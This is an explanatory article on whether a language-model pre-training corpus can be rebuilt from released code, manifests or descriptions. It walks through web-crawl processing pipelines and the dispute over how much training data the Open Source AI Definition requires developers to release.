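# Reproducibility of Pre-training Data: Can a Training Corpus Be Rebuilt from Released Code and Sources?

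## What a pre-training corpus is and what rebuilding one means

A pre-training corpus is the large body of text, computer code or captioned images on which developers first train a language or image model. Most of it comes from the public web. Pre-training adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it better predicts what comes next in the text. Developers then tune the model on much less data to follow instructions. Baack (2024) points out in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for Mozilla, that nobody could write or label that much text by hand. Developers therefore use programs to assemble it.

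Few developers publish their pre-training corpora. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) reported in *Dolma* that the makers of proprietary models disclosed little or nothing about their data, sometimes not even its size. The makers of the strongest downloadable models of the time, including Llama 2 and Mistral, also withheld their data and gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce it. An outsider who wants such a corpus has to rebuild it by collecting the sources again and processing them in the same way. How well this can work depends on what the developer released and how closely the copy must match the original.

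### Tokens and snapshots

Developers measure the size of a corpus in tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and predicts. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Different tokenizers cut the same text differently, so a token count means little without the tokenizer's name. Dolma, the open corpus that Soldaini and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI, contains 2,318 billion words, or 3,059 billion tokens with the tokenizer of Meta's LLaMA model.

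About four fifths of those tokens come from Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has archived web pages since the late 2000s and offers them for free. Baack examined 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 were trained on some filtered version of this archive. The archive covers only part of the web. The crawler chooses sites largely by how closely other sites link to them and takes only a sample of pages from each.

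Common Crawl publishes its archive as separate dated snapshots. The August 2026 snapshot contains 2.14 billion pages crawled over two weeks, including 0.7 billion at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). So two developers who both give "Common Crawl" as their source may have started from quite different pages.

Each snapshot comes in three file formats. WARC files hold the raw captures, which consist of the page's HTML, the server's response and a record of the request. WAT files hold metadata, such as the links on each page, and WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has already extracted. For August 2026, the compressed WARC files total about 85 tebibytes and the WET files about 6, so a team with little money has good reason to start from the WET files.

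### One page through the pipeline

The programs that turn raw captures into a corpus form a pipeline. Common Crawl's *Get Started* guide illustrates the file formats with Wikipedia's article on Saturn, and the same article can show what happens at each stage.

The process begins with fetching, which determines which captures, from which dates, enter the pool. On 30 November 2024, Common Crawl's crawler requested the Saturn article and stored a record of about 636,000 bytes. A developer can fetch that record without downloading the whole snapshot. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish language model, looked up pages in each snapshot's index and fetched only the matching parts of the WARC files. The capture date can matter even for a page that never changes, because Common Crawl cut off long pages at 1 mebibyte until March 2025 and has cut them off at 5 mebibytes since then, though the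 Saturn article is under both limits.

The developer next extracts the text, choosing which words on the page to keep. The WET version of the Saturn article opens with "Jump to content", "Main menu" and "move to sidebar", followed by many other menu entries. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, judged that WET files keep too much of this kind of text. To build FineWeb, Hugging Face's corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots, they instead ran the open-source extractor trafilatura on the WARC files. Small test models did clearly better when trained on its output than on the WET text. The Allen Institute's team used a different extractor, Resiliparse, for the corpus it describes in *Olmo 3* (2025), so the same capture of the Saturn article can yield at least three different texts.

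Language identification determines which documents count as English or another language. A small classifier scores each document, and the developer sets a cut-off. For English, Penedo and colleagues required a score of 0.65 in FineWeb, while Soldaini and colleagues required 0.5 in Dolma. The Saturn article should pass both cut-offs, but a page of mixed English and Spanish that scores 0.6 would pass only Dolma's.

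Rule-based filters then discard documents that don't look like ordinary prose because they are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. The filters for C4, a widely used corpus from 2019, removed every page that contained a curly bracket and every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. The punctuation rule would remove most of a table of Saturn's moons. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule alone removed around 30% of all tokens, and they adopted only the other C4 rules. For Olmo 3, similar rules and the language test together cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

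Near-duplicate removal determines which copy of a text stays in the corpus. Many texts have several copies, because sites mirror one another and Wikipedia ranks so high that every recent snapshot includes pages from it. The usual method is MinHash. In FineWeb's version, the program breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences, applies 112 hash functions that turn every sequence into a number, and records the smallest number from each function. If two documents share a proportion *s* of their sequences, each of their 112 recorded numbers matches with probability *s*. The program divides the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats two documents as duplicates when all eight match in at least one group, which happens with probability $1-(1-s^8)^{14}$. This probability rises gradually with similarity, without a sharp cutoff. Hugging Face calculates in its longer account of FineWeb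 that it is 56% at a similarity of 0.7, 77% at 0.75 and 92% at 0.8.

FineWeb's program then keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster of duplicates, while the *Olmo 3* team kept the most recent. Whether duplicates are removed across snapshots or only within each one matters more. With the same matching parameters, Penedo and colleagues got 4 trillion tokens when they deduplicated all 96 snapshots together and 20 trillion when they deduplicated each snapshot separately. They adopted the second method, so the Saturn article could appear in the corpus up to 96 times.

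Many pipelines add a quality classifier to select the pages the developer thinks are worth training on. To make FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Hugging Face had a large language model score about half a million pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate those scores, and kept only pages that scored 3 or more. This removed 92% of FineWeb. Different training examples would produce a different classifier and a different selection of pages. The Olmo 3 team, for instance, trained its classifier to favour text that resembles chatbot conversations and plain-language answers to questions. Soldaini and colleagues object to the word "quality" because they consider the filters' criteria "inherently ideological", and for Dolma's web pages they relied on rules alone.

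Mixing, the last stage, sets how much of each source the model sees and how often. Web pages made up 87% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 pool but 76% of the final mix, while the team repeated its 137 billion tokens of program code to reach 409 billion. Wikipedia is also a separate source in that mix, so its Saturn page can enter by a second route. Such overlap is common. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes a small model for phones and similar devices, combined several open corpora and found that removing duplicates across them cut 11.6% of the tokens, mostly because three of the corpora came from Common Crawl.

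### What a developer can release

The most complete release is the corpus itself, which leaves someone rebuilding it almost nothing to find. Even then, the published corpus may not exactly match the data used in training. The Olmo 3 team calls its published mixes reconstructions of the data it sampled during its training runs.

A developer who cannot or will not release the text can instead publish a manifest, a list that identifies every item by address, archive location or hash. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev et al., 2026) does this for 122 million documents from German university websites, with an index of addresses and capture times and a tool that retrieves and processes the source documents. Each document's identifier is a hash of its extracted text, a short code that changes if the text changes, so a rebuilder can check the copy one document at a time. *Lit2Vec* (2026) describes a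 similar arrangement for chemistry papers, many of which have licences that forbid redistribution.

A manifest lists exactly what the rebuilder needs, but the rebuilder still has to find it. This may be easy while an archive keeps the captures, but it is much harder when the manifest points to the live web. DataComp, a collection of captioned images, is a list of image addresses. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) tried a large part of that list and reports that 76.1% of the addresses tried had yielded a file by April 2026, but only 39.6% had yielded a usable image. The second figure is lower partly because the study rejected small images.

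If a developer releases code but not data, the rebuilder needs to know which snapshots the developer ran the code on, and with which settings and software versions. The rebuilder also needs every file the code loads, such as lists of blocked sites and trained classifiers, which are easy to overlook. Meta said it had used Llama 2 to help build the quality classifiers for Llama 3's data but, as Hugging Face notes, it did not publish the classifiers. An outsider with the rest of the pipeline would have to train replacements and hope they picked similar pages.

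Rebuilding a corpus from a prose description requires the most guessing. "We kept English pages and removed near-duplicates" could describe a language-identification cut-off of 0.5 or 0.65, and it fits both the 4-trillion-token and the 20-trillion-token versions of the FineWeb data. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) cites a similar problem in medicine. When Johnson, Pollard and Mark tried in 2017 to replicate studies that predicted patient deaths, the written descriptions were not enough to collect matching data.

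Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, grade experiments by what a team shares: a description only, a description with code, a description with data, or all three. This scale fits corpora fairly well. The more a team shares, the easier it is for others to get the same result. But Semmelrock and colleagues also point out that rerunning the same code on the same data will repeat the original errors.

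### How alike is alike enough

People who say that a corpus can or cannot be rebuilt often have different standards of sameness in mind. There are at least four.

- Identical bytes. Every file in the rebuild has the same content hash as its original. A download of the published Dolma files should meet this standard, and a single extra space would break it.
- The same documents. The rebuild contains the same pages, though their order or exact wording may differ. Two teams that process the same capture of the Saturn article, one with the menu entries left in and the other without them, have the same document and different bytes.
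- The same statistical make-up. The individual pages differ, but sources, topics and lengths occur in similar proportions. The Olmo 3 team made a small mix for experiments and a final one about 38 times larger. Web pages supply 76.9% of the tokens in the small mix and 76.1% in the large one, and program code about 7% in both.
- The same behaviour in a model. Training on the rebuild gives a model that performs like one trained on the original. Before Penedo and colleagues added their later filters, their data already matched RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus with its own selection of pages, on the average score of small test models.

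A rebuilt corpus with identical bytes also meets every standard below that one on the list, but meeting a lower standard doesn't guarantee meeting a higher one. The last standard is looser than it sounds, because "behaviour" in the FineWeb comparison means an average over eight benchmarks, and two models with equal averages can still have memorised quite different things.

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines "reproducibility" as getting consistent results from the original data and code, where one can often expect nearly bit-for-bit agreement. It defines "replicability" as getting consistent results from newly collected data. (The ACM, the main professional society for computing, used the two words the other way round until it swapped them, as announced in its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*.) Running the developer's code on the same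 archived captures is an attempt at reproduction, so it makes sense to ask for the same documents or even the same bytes. Gathering fresh pages by similar methods is replication, which can at best produce a similar make-up or similar behaviour. A corpus is both the result of one procedure and the raw material for the next, so a team can repeat a training experiment with identical settings and still only replicate its finding if the corpus was built from other pages.

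### Why people want a rebuild

One reason to rebuild a corpus is to change a model by changing its pre-training data. Someone who wants to know what a model would be like without social media posts, or with twice as much Turkish text, has to alter the corpus and train again. For that purpose, a rebuilt corpus is usually good enough if a model trained on it behaves similarly to the original model.

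Checking scientific claims can require more than a corpus with the same make-up as the original. Soldaini and colleagues list several lines of research that depend on open data, including how much text a model memorises, how removing duplicates affects the model, and which training documents contributed to a given output. A corpus with the same make-up might answer the questions about proportions, but tracing an output to its source requires the actual documents.

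Researchers also inspect corpora for test contamination, social bias and planted data. Test contamination means that benchmark questions were already in the training data, so a high score may reflect memorisation. Planted data is text that an attacker puts on web pages in the hope that a crawler will collect it and a model will learn some hidden behaviour from it. A lookalike corpus may be enough for studying bias, at least where the bias comes from the shared source. Baack argues that Common Crawl's reliance on links makes sites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to appear, and any rebuild from the same archive would share that bias. A lookalike is almost useless for finding contamination or planted text, because the page that contains it may be in one snapshot and missing from the next.

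Inspecting a corpus does not always require its full text, however. *Data Portraits* (2023) describes a compact hashed record that anyone can use to check whether a corpus contained a particular passage. The record helps only people who already have a passage to look up, and nobody can train a model on it.

Supporters of the Open Source AI Definition, a standard for when an AI system counts as open source, hold that a developer has released enough if it publishes the code and describes the data in such detail that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system. Critics hold that the developer must release the data itself, because no description or program can replace the documents it used for training. Others would accept any open corpus that produces a comparably good model, even if it contains different documents.

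## The view that documentation and code are enough

In October 2024, the board of the Open Source Initiative approved version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition. The Initiative is a nonprofit that also maintains the older Open Source Definition for software and approves the licences that satisfy it. More than 100 people from 27 countries helped draft the AI Definition, according to the Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). Under the AI Definition, an AI system is open source if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. To exercise those freedoms, people need the system in the "preferred form" for making changes. For ordinary software, that form is the source code. For a trained model, the preferred form is less obvious, and the drafters argued most about whether it includes the training data.

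The Open Source Initiative decided that a developer may withhold data it cannot share, provided it describes that data thoroughly. Many developers can lawfully train on material they cannot lawfully share, such as patients' records and much of the web. Supporters of the decision argue that if such a developer releases the model, all its code and a full account of its sources, other people can run the model, change it and train their own by the same method. They also argue that if the Initiative required the data as well, closed developers would keep using all of this material while open developers could use only a small part of it.

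### What version 1.0 requires

The Definition requires a developer to publish the model's parameters, the code and what it calls Data Information. The code must be the complete source code for training and running the system, with the settings used, and it must fully specify how the developer processed and filtered the data. An outsider could see from this code where the developer set the cut-off for classifying text as English, and whether the developer removed duplicates across snapshots or only within each one.

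The Definition is less clear about whether developers must release trained quality classifiers. A classifier consists mostly of parameters, but these belong to the pipeline, not the released model, and the Definition's examples of code do not mention them. Still, a developer who withheld the classifier would arguably not have fully specified the filtering.

Data Information must be detailed enough "that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It has to cover where all the training data came from and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all the publicly available data and all the data that third parties supply, including data they sell, and say where to get each.

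The standard applies to the finished system, not the dataset. It matches only the last of the four kinds of sameness set out earlier, similar behaviour in a model. A rebuilder could therefore use quite different documents and still succeed, as long as the resulting model was close enough to the original.

Nobody has specified how close a rebuilt system must be to count as "substantially equivalent". The Definition defines "AI system" and "machine learning" but not this phrase, and it gives no benchmark or margin of error. In October 2024, a participant in quaid's forum thread *Proposal to achieve consensus for the 1.0 release* complained that the Initiative's FAQ didn't explain the phrase either. They pointed out that in computer science, two programs are equivalent if they always give the same output for the same input in comparable time. A retrained language model could hardly pass that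 test, so the drafters must have meant something looser.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defines a "skilled person" as someone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for the task. Commenters on an earlier draft in the Initiative's forum traced the phrase to patent law, where an inventor must describe an invention well enough for such a person to make it. Patent examiners and courts decide whether the inventor has done so, but the Definition has no equivalent of them. A critic argued in the forum thread *Open Source to require documentation for the first time for AI?* that the only possible judge was the Initiative, which would have to examine every system separately.

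### How the wording changed

Draft 0.0.8 of the Open Source Initiative's open source AI definition asked for enough information to "recreate a substantially equivalent system using the same or similar data", but listed the training datasets as optional. When it announced the next draft, 0.0.9, the Initiative called training data "a benefit, not a requirement". The phrase about similar data was still there in August 2024, when Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024) quoted it. The first release candidate, that October, dropped the phrase and replaced "recreate" with "build".

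In the changelog, the drafters say only that they rewrote the passage for clarity after feedback. The Open Source Initiative gives a fuller reason in *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments*, stating that open source has never aimed at reproducible software and that reproducible AI science is not the objective either. Critics had also found a problem with the old phrase. One asked in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* whether a system would fail the definition if outsiders could not get the same or similar data, or whether this was an intended loophole. Deleting the phrase made that question less conspicuous without answering it.

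The old wording at least suggested a way to test the instructions by giving a skilled person similar data and seeing whether they work. The new wording doesn't specify which data the person should have. If they can use only data that outsiders can obtain, a model trained mostly on private records would usually fail. If they can use any comparable data they own, almost any complete set of instructions would pass. The Initiative's examples point to the second reading.

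A forum member translating the text into Japanese noticed the loosening. In a comment on the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC1 is available for comments*, the translator rated the old standard at 8 or higher and the new one at around 6 or 7, on a scale where 10 is an identical system. The translator was less worried about this because the new draft described the required information in much more detail. The second release candidate went further, changing a "detailed" description of the data to a "complete" one, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC2 is available for comments*.

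The drafters lowered the target and raised the documentation requirement. This is probably a good trade for someone rebuilding a corpus, since a full list of sources is useful whether or not anyone has defined success.

### Four classes of data

What a developer must publish depends on what the law lets others do with the data. The Open Source Initiative's FAQ divides data into four classes.

| Class | What it covers | What the developer must publish | What a rebuilder can do |
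|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, keep, change and pass on | The data | Download it |
| Public | Data that others can inspect for as long as it stays available | Full details of where to get it | Fetch it again, if it is still there |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, sometimes for a fee | Full details of where to get it | Request or buy it |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer has an explainable reason to withhold, such as personal information | A detailed description of its content, collection and characteristics | Gather other data of the same kind |

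The rule for open data is firmer in the FAQ than in the Definition. When the Initiative announced the first release candidate, it admitted that it had "failed to make clear" the basic rule that developers must share data if they can, and it promised to look for a better way to express it. Version 1.0, the final text, requires a description of all the data and lists of what is public or obtainable, but it still doesn't require developers to release a dataset.

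The Open Source Initiative's later summaries vary too. In its 2025 report, it asked for the complete training data or, where a developer can't distribute it, "detailed information enabling its reproduction". That wording suggests that outsiders can rebuild the dataset, which version 1.0 does not guarantee. The Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) mentions either the data or "a detailed account of how the data was built", as if the developer could choose. Both are short explanations for a general audience, so it would be unfair to treat them as precise rules, but a developer looking for the minimum requirement could find different answers in version 1.0 and the two summaries.

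Public data matters most for language models because much of their training data comes from web pages that developers can read but may not be free to republish. The Initiative concedes in the FAQ that this data "can degrade as links or references are lost". It hopes that communities will develop standards and tools to address this, and it relies on Data Information when the data is no longer available.

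Web addresses and site descriptions are a weak fallback, because once a page has disappeared, its address no longer works and a description of the website does not contain the page's text. A developer who lists live addresses has arguably stated where to obtain the data as fully as one who names archived Common Crawl snapshots, but the live addresses are far more likely to fail.

### What a second hospital can rebuild

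When data can't be shared, a rebuilder has only its description. In the FAQ's hospital example, the first developer should reveal enough for another hospital to create a dataset "with identical structure" from its own patients' records. *How we passed the AI conundrums*, an October 2024 post by the Open Source Initiative, gives a similar example about a model that recognises bone cancer. The developer can't share its data, so someone else trains on other X-rays and gets a "slightly different" system.

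Suppose the first hospital publishes its model and code, and describes which patients it included, which machines took the images and how its radiologists labelled the images. The second hospital can choose patients by the same criteria, have its own radiologists follow the same labelling procedure and run the same training code. It can also continue training the first hospital's model on its own images, which usually takes far less data than training from scratch. Before doing either, it can test the published model on its own patients.

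The second hospital can't rebuild the first hospital's dataset. If radiologists at the first hospital mislabelled a batch of scans, an accurate account of the labelling procedure would not reveal the mistake. The second hospital also couldn't search the original images for patients who appeared in both the training and test sets, an overlap that would have inflated the published accuracy. Its own dataset will have the same columns and categories, but the mix of cases will be similar only if the two hospitals treat similar patients. A children's hospital and a cancer centre could follow the same instructions and produce very different datasets.

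Comparing the two models is also difficult because some measures of accuracy depend on how common the disease is among the patients tested. In a hypothetical example, the first hospital's model detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If 8% of the first hospital's patients have cancer, about 61% of those the model flags are ill. If only 2% of the second hospital's patients have cancer, the figure for the same model there is about 27%. The Definition doesn't specify a measure or a group of patients, so the hospitals would have to agree on both before they could call two models equivalent.

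In the bone cancer example, the Initiative also asks for an anonymised sample of the data. The sample would help the second hospital check that its own files have the right format, but version 1.0 does not require one.

The hospital example works because other hospitals have their own patients and can collect similar records. If a company trained a model on its customers' private messages, most outsiders could not collect comparable data, even if the company described the messages perfectly.

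### Whether data is source code

The Initiative denies that training data is the source code of a model. Its FAQ gives the Linux kernel as an example of ordinary software, which people write and others can read and reliably rebuild from the code. A language model, by contrast, acquires its behaviour during training, which even its makers find hard to repeat. This is a fair reply to one critic of draft 0.0.9, who wanted developers to provide enough for "an exact copy" of the model. Another participant in that discussion doubted that complete data would be enough to produce an exact copy.

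But the difficulty of repeating a training run is no reason to withhold the documents used in it. Open Future, a European think tank that broadly welcomed the Definition, made a related objection in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024). It agreed that data is not the exact counterpart of source code, but said that "open source" can apply to AI only by analogy and that the training data is the component most like a source.

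The Initiative also argues, more practically, that people who modify models work from the parameters and the code. FLOSShub's *FLOSS Research* (2024) records that in early 2024 four working groups examined Llama 2, Pythia, BLOOM and the computer-vision library OpenCV and voted on which components to require. According to the FAQ, the volunteers considered the code for training and data processing more important for modification than access to the data. But when a critic on the Open Source Initiative's forum asked 15 practitioners whether they would rather modify a model through its data or its parameters, 87% chose the data. The poll was too small to settle the question, and the critic had already taken a side, but the volunteers weren't a representative sample of developers either.

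The answer probably depends on the modification. A developer can teach a model a new task by starting from the parameters and adding new examples, but needs the corpus itself to remove a source such as social media posts. The FAQ suggests a change of the second kind, in which others drop the non-public data and train a new system on the rest. Its answer on how to fix a faulty system also includes "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form for modification. But when the Initiative announced draft 0.0.9, it had written that training data was not part of that form.

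One of the Initiative's favourite examples also depends on access to the training data. In its September 2026 post, the Open Source Initiative praised a study in which researchers added new information to the training data of Olmo, the Allen Institute's language model, and observed what the model memorised and forgot. The researchers used the full training dataset and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A model can satisfy the Definition even if its training data can't be shared, but the researchers would not have had the full dataset for such a model.

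### The comparison with reproducible builds

Programmers call a build reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code under the same conditions gets exactly the same program. Users can then check that nobody has tampered with the version they downloaded. The Open Source Definition for software doesn't require reproducible builds, but a separate project, Reproducible Builds, adds that requirement for those who want it. The Open Source Initiative argues that AI should work the same way. In its view, its definition of open source AI sets a minimum that doesn't hinder reproducibility, and others are free to ask for more.

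The comparison with open-source software holds only where the developer has released the data. Volunteers can make an old open-source program reproducible without the original programmer's help because the licence guarantees them the source code, but they can't do the same for a model whose corpus they have never seen, however good the description. The FAQ's claim that the Definition "enables" full reproducibility is therefore wrong for such a model.

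The Initiative also draws a better software analogy, to GNU Emacs, a text editor that is open source even when it runs on macOS or Solaris and depends on system libraries whose code is secret. Similarly, a model could be open even though it depends on data that its developer can't share. The analogy suits obtainable data quite well, since anyone can buy a dataset that is on sale, just as anyone can buy a Mac. It suits private data less well, because a programmer can replace a closed library with an open one and check that the editor still works, whereas someone who replaces a private dataset has to train the model again and will get a different model.

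### Whether open data would confine open AI to a niche

In *How we passed the AI conundrums*, the Open Source Initiative argues that if only models trained on freely shareable data could count as open source, there would be few of them and they would be weak. It calls such data "a tiny fraction" of what powerful systems need. It also says a strict rule would keep open source AI out of medicine. Open Future agreed with the first argument in 2024, writing that openly licensed material lacked the volume and variety to train large models and that nearly all open projects depended heavily on text scraped from the web.

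The niche has grown since then. The Initiative's 2025 report mentions new open datasets, including Common Pile from the research group EleutherAI, and describes the Allen Institute's OLMo models as "trained entirely on open datasets". Some medical data is also open. A forum participant pointed to published clinical trial data and to ChEMBL, a chemistry database that researchers use to predict the biological activity of compounds. These examples show that open medical models are possible, but not that open data could replace private scans or patient records.

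The niche argument is also stronger against a strict rule than against the compromise that quaid proposed shortly before the release. That compromise would have admitted only open and public data in version 1.0 and left the obtainable and unshareable classes for a later version. Most language models could still have qualified in principle, because web pages count as public data. It would have excluded models that relied on bought datasets or hospital records, at least for a time. Its supporters thought it would be easier to relax a narrow definition later than to tighten a broad one.

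The Initiative's representative replied that this too would confine open source AI to a niche, and that nearly three years of discussion had produced no better solution than the existing draft. The representative also mentioned that large corporations disliked the code requirements, which shows that the Definition requires a lot of developers even without the data.

### Which models passed

While the Definition was being drafted, volunteers checked existing models against it. According to the Open Source Initiative, five passed: EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute's OLMo, Google's T5, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences or legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both.

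These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they are little help in judging whether a description can replace the data. The Allen Institute had published OLMo's corpus, Dolma, and outsiders could also download C4, which Google used to train T5. The Initiative also does not report that anyone tried to build an equivalent of any of these models.

The Initiative stresses that the results are not certifications. It reviews legal documents such as licences and does not intend to review individual AI systems, just as it does not review individual programs. In *How to contribute*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, nickvidal invited the community to submit systems, evaluate them together and vote on the ones they liked. A developer can therefore declare its own Data Information sufficient, and no official body will decide whether a skilled person could use it.

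A model's licence doesn't show whether its training corpus can be rebuilt, either. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report have licences the Initiative approves, but cautions that these models don't necessarily meet its Open Source AI Definition.

### The dispute since the release

The argument continued inside the Initiative after version 1.0 came out. In early 2025, Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy and Richard Fontana, a Red Hat lawyer and former director of the Initiative, ran for its board on a joint platform. According to a petition quoted by FOSS Force (2025), their most significant proposal was to repeal the Definition. The Initiative excluded the votes for both of them and for a third candidate from the results.

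According to the Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025), the reason was that two of the three had not signed the current board agreement and one had returned it late. Kuhn objected in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* (2025) that the demand to sign within 47 hours came after voting had closed and differed from what candidates had heard at their orientation. He and Fontana also opposed the agreement's requirement that directors "support publicly all Board decisions" (quoted in Open Source Watch, *Open Source Initiative Election*). The Initiative did not publish their vote totals, so outsiders cannot tell how much support the call for repeal had.

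The Initiative then held no board election in the spring of 2026 and set up a working group to review how it selects directors, with recommendations due by September, as the news site LWN reported in *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle*. In May the analyst firm RedMonk wrote in *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* that there was still no consensus on data licences or on who should settle the matter.

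In October 2026 the Initiative opened a series of discussions about the Definition's future. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced meetings in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October and in Barcelona on 27 October, for people from universities, industry, government and civil society. The Initiative organised the Raleigh meeting with Duke University. That meeting was meant to inform a research agenda and help people apply the Definition in practice, according to the Initiative's *OSI brings the State of the Source to All Things Open 2026* (2026). The salons follow the Chatham House Rule, so participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. On 1 December 2026 the Initiative's website still listed version 1.0, which does not define "substantially equivalent".

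## The view that the data itself must be released

The Definition's strongest critics want the training data itself, so a clearer meaning of "substantially equivalent" would not satisfy them. They argue that the data is part of the system, and that without it other people can neither check the developer's work nor change it freely. Three days after version 1.0 came out, Bradley Kühn (2024) complained in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that the Definition "fails to require reproducibility by the public". Kühn works at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, and later ran for the Initiative's board. He blamed the Initiative's view that a definition was pointless if no existing system could meet it. In his opinion, this let the first companies to release models decide what "open source" would mean.

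Kühn is less sure. He regards publicly available, freely licensed training data as the ideal, but writes that he doesn't know "for sure (yet)" whether it is the only way to respect users' rights. He finds the relation between a model and its training data philosophically harder than that between a program and its source code, because training condenses the data into a table of numbers and loses much of the detail. He expects a good answer to take at least a decade and wanted the Initiative to call its text "recommendations" until then. His post is therefore a better argument against settling the matter in 2024 than for any particular rule about data.

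In October 2024 the Software Freedom Conservancy announced a joint statement from the committee it had convened on AI programming assistants, warning that the public could reproduce none of the systems then available. That was too strong as a claim about language models in general, because the Allen Institute had already published OLMo's corpus and training code, though few people could have afforded to repeat the training.

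### What people can't do without the data

Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist in Paris and a developer of the Debian operating system, took part in the Initiative's drafting process. In a message quoted in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024), he wrote that he had "fought (and lost)" to make access to training data mandatory. He argued, in a passage quoted in the forum post *The Open Source(ish) AI Definition (OSAID)*, that the freedom to modify a system should include the ability to redistribute its original training dataset, because people can change much less without it. In *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, posted to a Debian mailing list, Zacchiroli (2025) added that the "most general" way to modify a model starts from the full dataset and pipeline.

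He doesn't deny that people can do a lot with the parameters alone, such as fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples). Mo Zhou, another Debian developer, lists changes for which he thinks the model file isn't enough, including a new tokenizer, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) and a better architecture. The context window doesn't belong on the list, since developers do lengthen it in downloaded models by training them further. But a new architecture usually requires training from scratch. Without the original data, a developer has to train on different documents, and can't tell whether a change in the results comes from the architecture or from the documents.

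EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* gives the example of the Pile, an 800-gigabyte corpus the group published in late 2020. The developers of RWKV and Mamba, two alternatives to the usual transformer design, later used it as a shared standard so that they could compare models trained on identical data.

Critics also doubt that anyone can check a description without the data. In the replies to the forum post, a defender of the Definition argued that a model trained on unknown or private data would fail anyway, because nobody could reproduce it. A critic answered that the developer could describe a plausible public dataset instead. This "facade dataset" might even be a real part of the training data, with the awkward parts left out. Every listed source would then be genuine, and an outsider who followed the list could not tell that it was incomplete. This is a serious problem for a standard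 that relies on the developer's own account and has no official examiner.

The Open Source Initiative answers mainly by citing the legal and technical constraints that led it to Data Information. Richard Fontana, who later ran for the board with Kühn, made the niche argument early in the drafting, predicting in the forum thread *Training data access* that a strict rule would leave "few, if any, open source models other than perhaps some toy examples". He also asked why open source AI should not benefit from fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

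These replies explain why a developer may be unable to release its data, but they don't show that other people can modify the model as freely as the developer can. A critic can accept every legal point and still conclude that a model released without its data isn't open source.

The Free Software Foundation, the organisation behind the older free software definition, takes roughly that position. According to its *Free Software Supporter* (2024), the Foundation's preliminary statement of 22 October 2024 requires free software, as well as training data and scripts that respect the freedoms to use, study, change and share. FOSS Force quotes the statement as covering "all its training data" and reports that the Foundation recognises this could sometimes cause legitimate conflicts.

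The Free Software Foundation's slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference added that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further. They list as an open question whether it is morally justifiable to use an application whose training data is unavailable. The Foundation can therefore call a hospital's model nonfree without telling the hospital to stop using it, an option that tends to be missing from the Initiative's niche argument. By April 2026, when it criticised "Responsible AI" licences for forbidding certain uses, the Foundation was asking for "complete training inputs", the training settings, the trained model and the source code, as the news site Slashdot reported.

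### Equal access for author and recipient

Much of the dispute concerns the phrase "preferred form" for making changes, which both sides can claim. In *Back to basics*, a comment on the news site LWN, pabs (2025) suggested returning to the phrase's purpose and argued that free software aims to give the author and later recipients nearly equal access to a work. Full equality is impossible, because part of any work exists only in the author's mind and many people can't afford the necessary computers. But if the author withholds the training data, recipients are worse off than the author even when they have enough computing power.

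This argument does not depend on which form most programmers prefer. A company that keeps its corpus and starts from it whenever it trains a new version has an option that everyone else lacks, even if most users would rather fine-tune.

Another commenter, Wol, asked what happens if the author no longer has the data either. A developer might feed books from Project Gutenberg straight into training and never store a copy. The developer would be sharing everything it had, and Wol thought recipients should not demand extra work. A third commenter, farnz, replied that by this reasoning a company could sell a product with a compiled Linux kernel and call it free because its supplier never gave it the source code. The cases differ, since that source code once existed and its licence entitles recipients to it. Still, farnz is right on the broader point that Debian can decline to call something free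 without accusing its author of anything.

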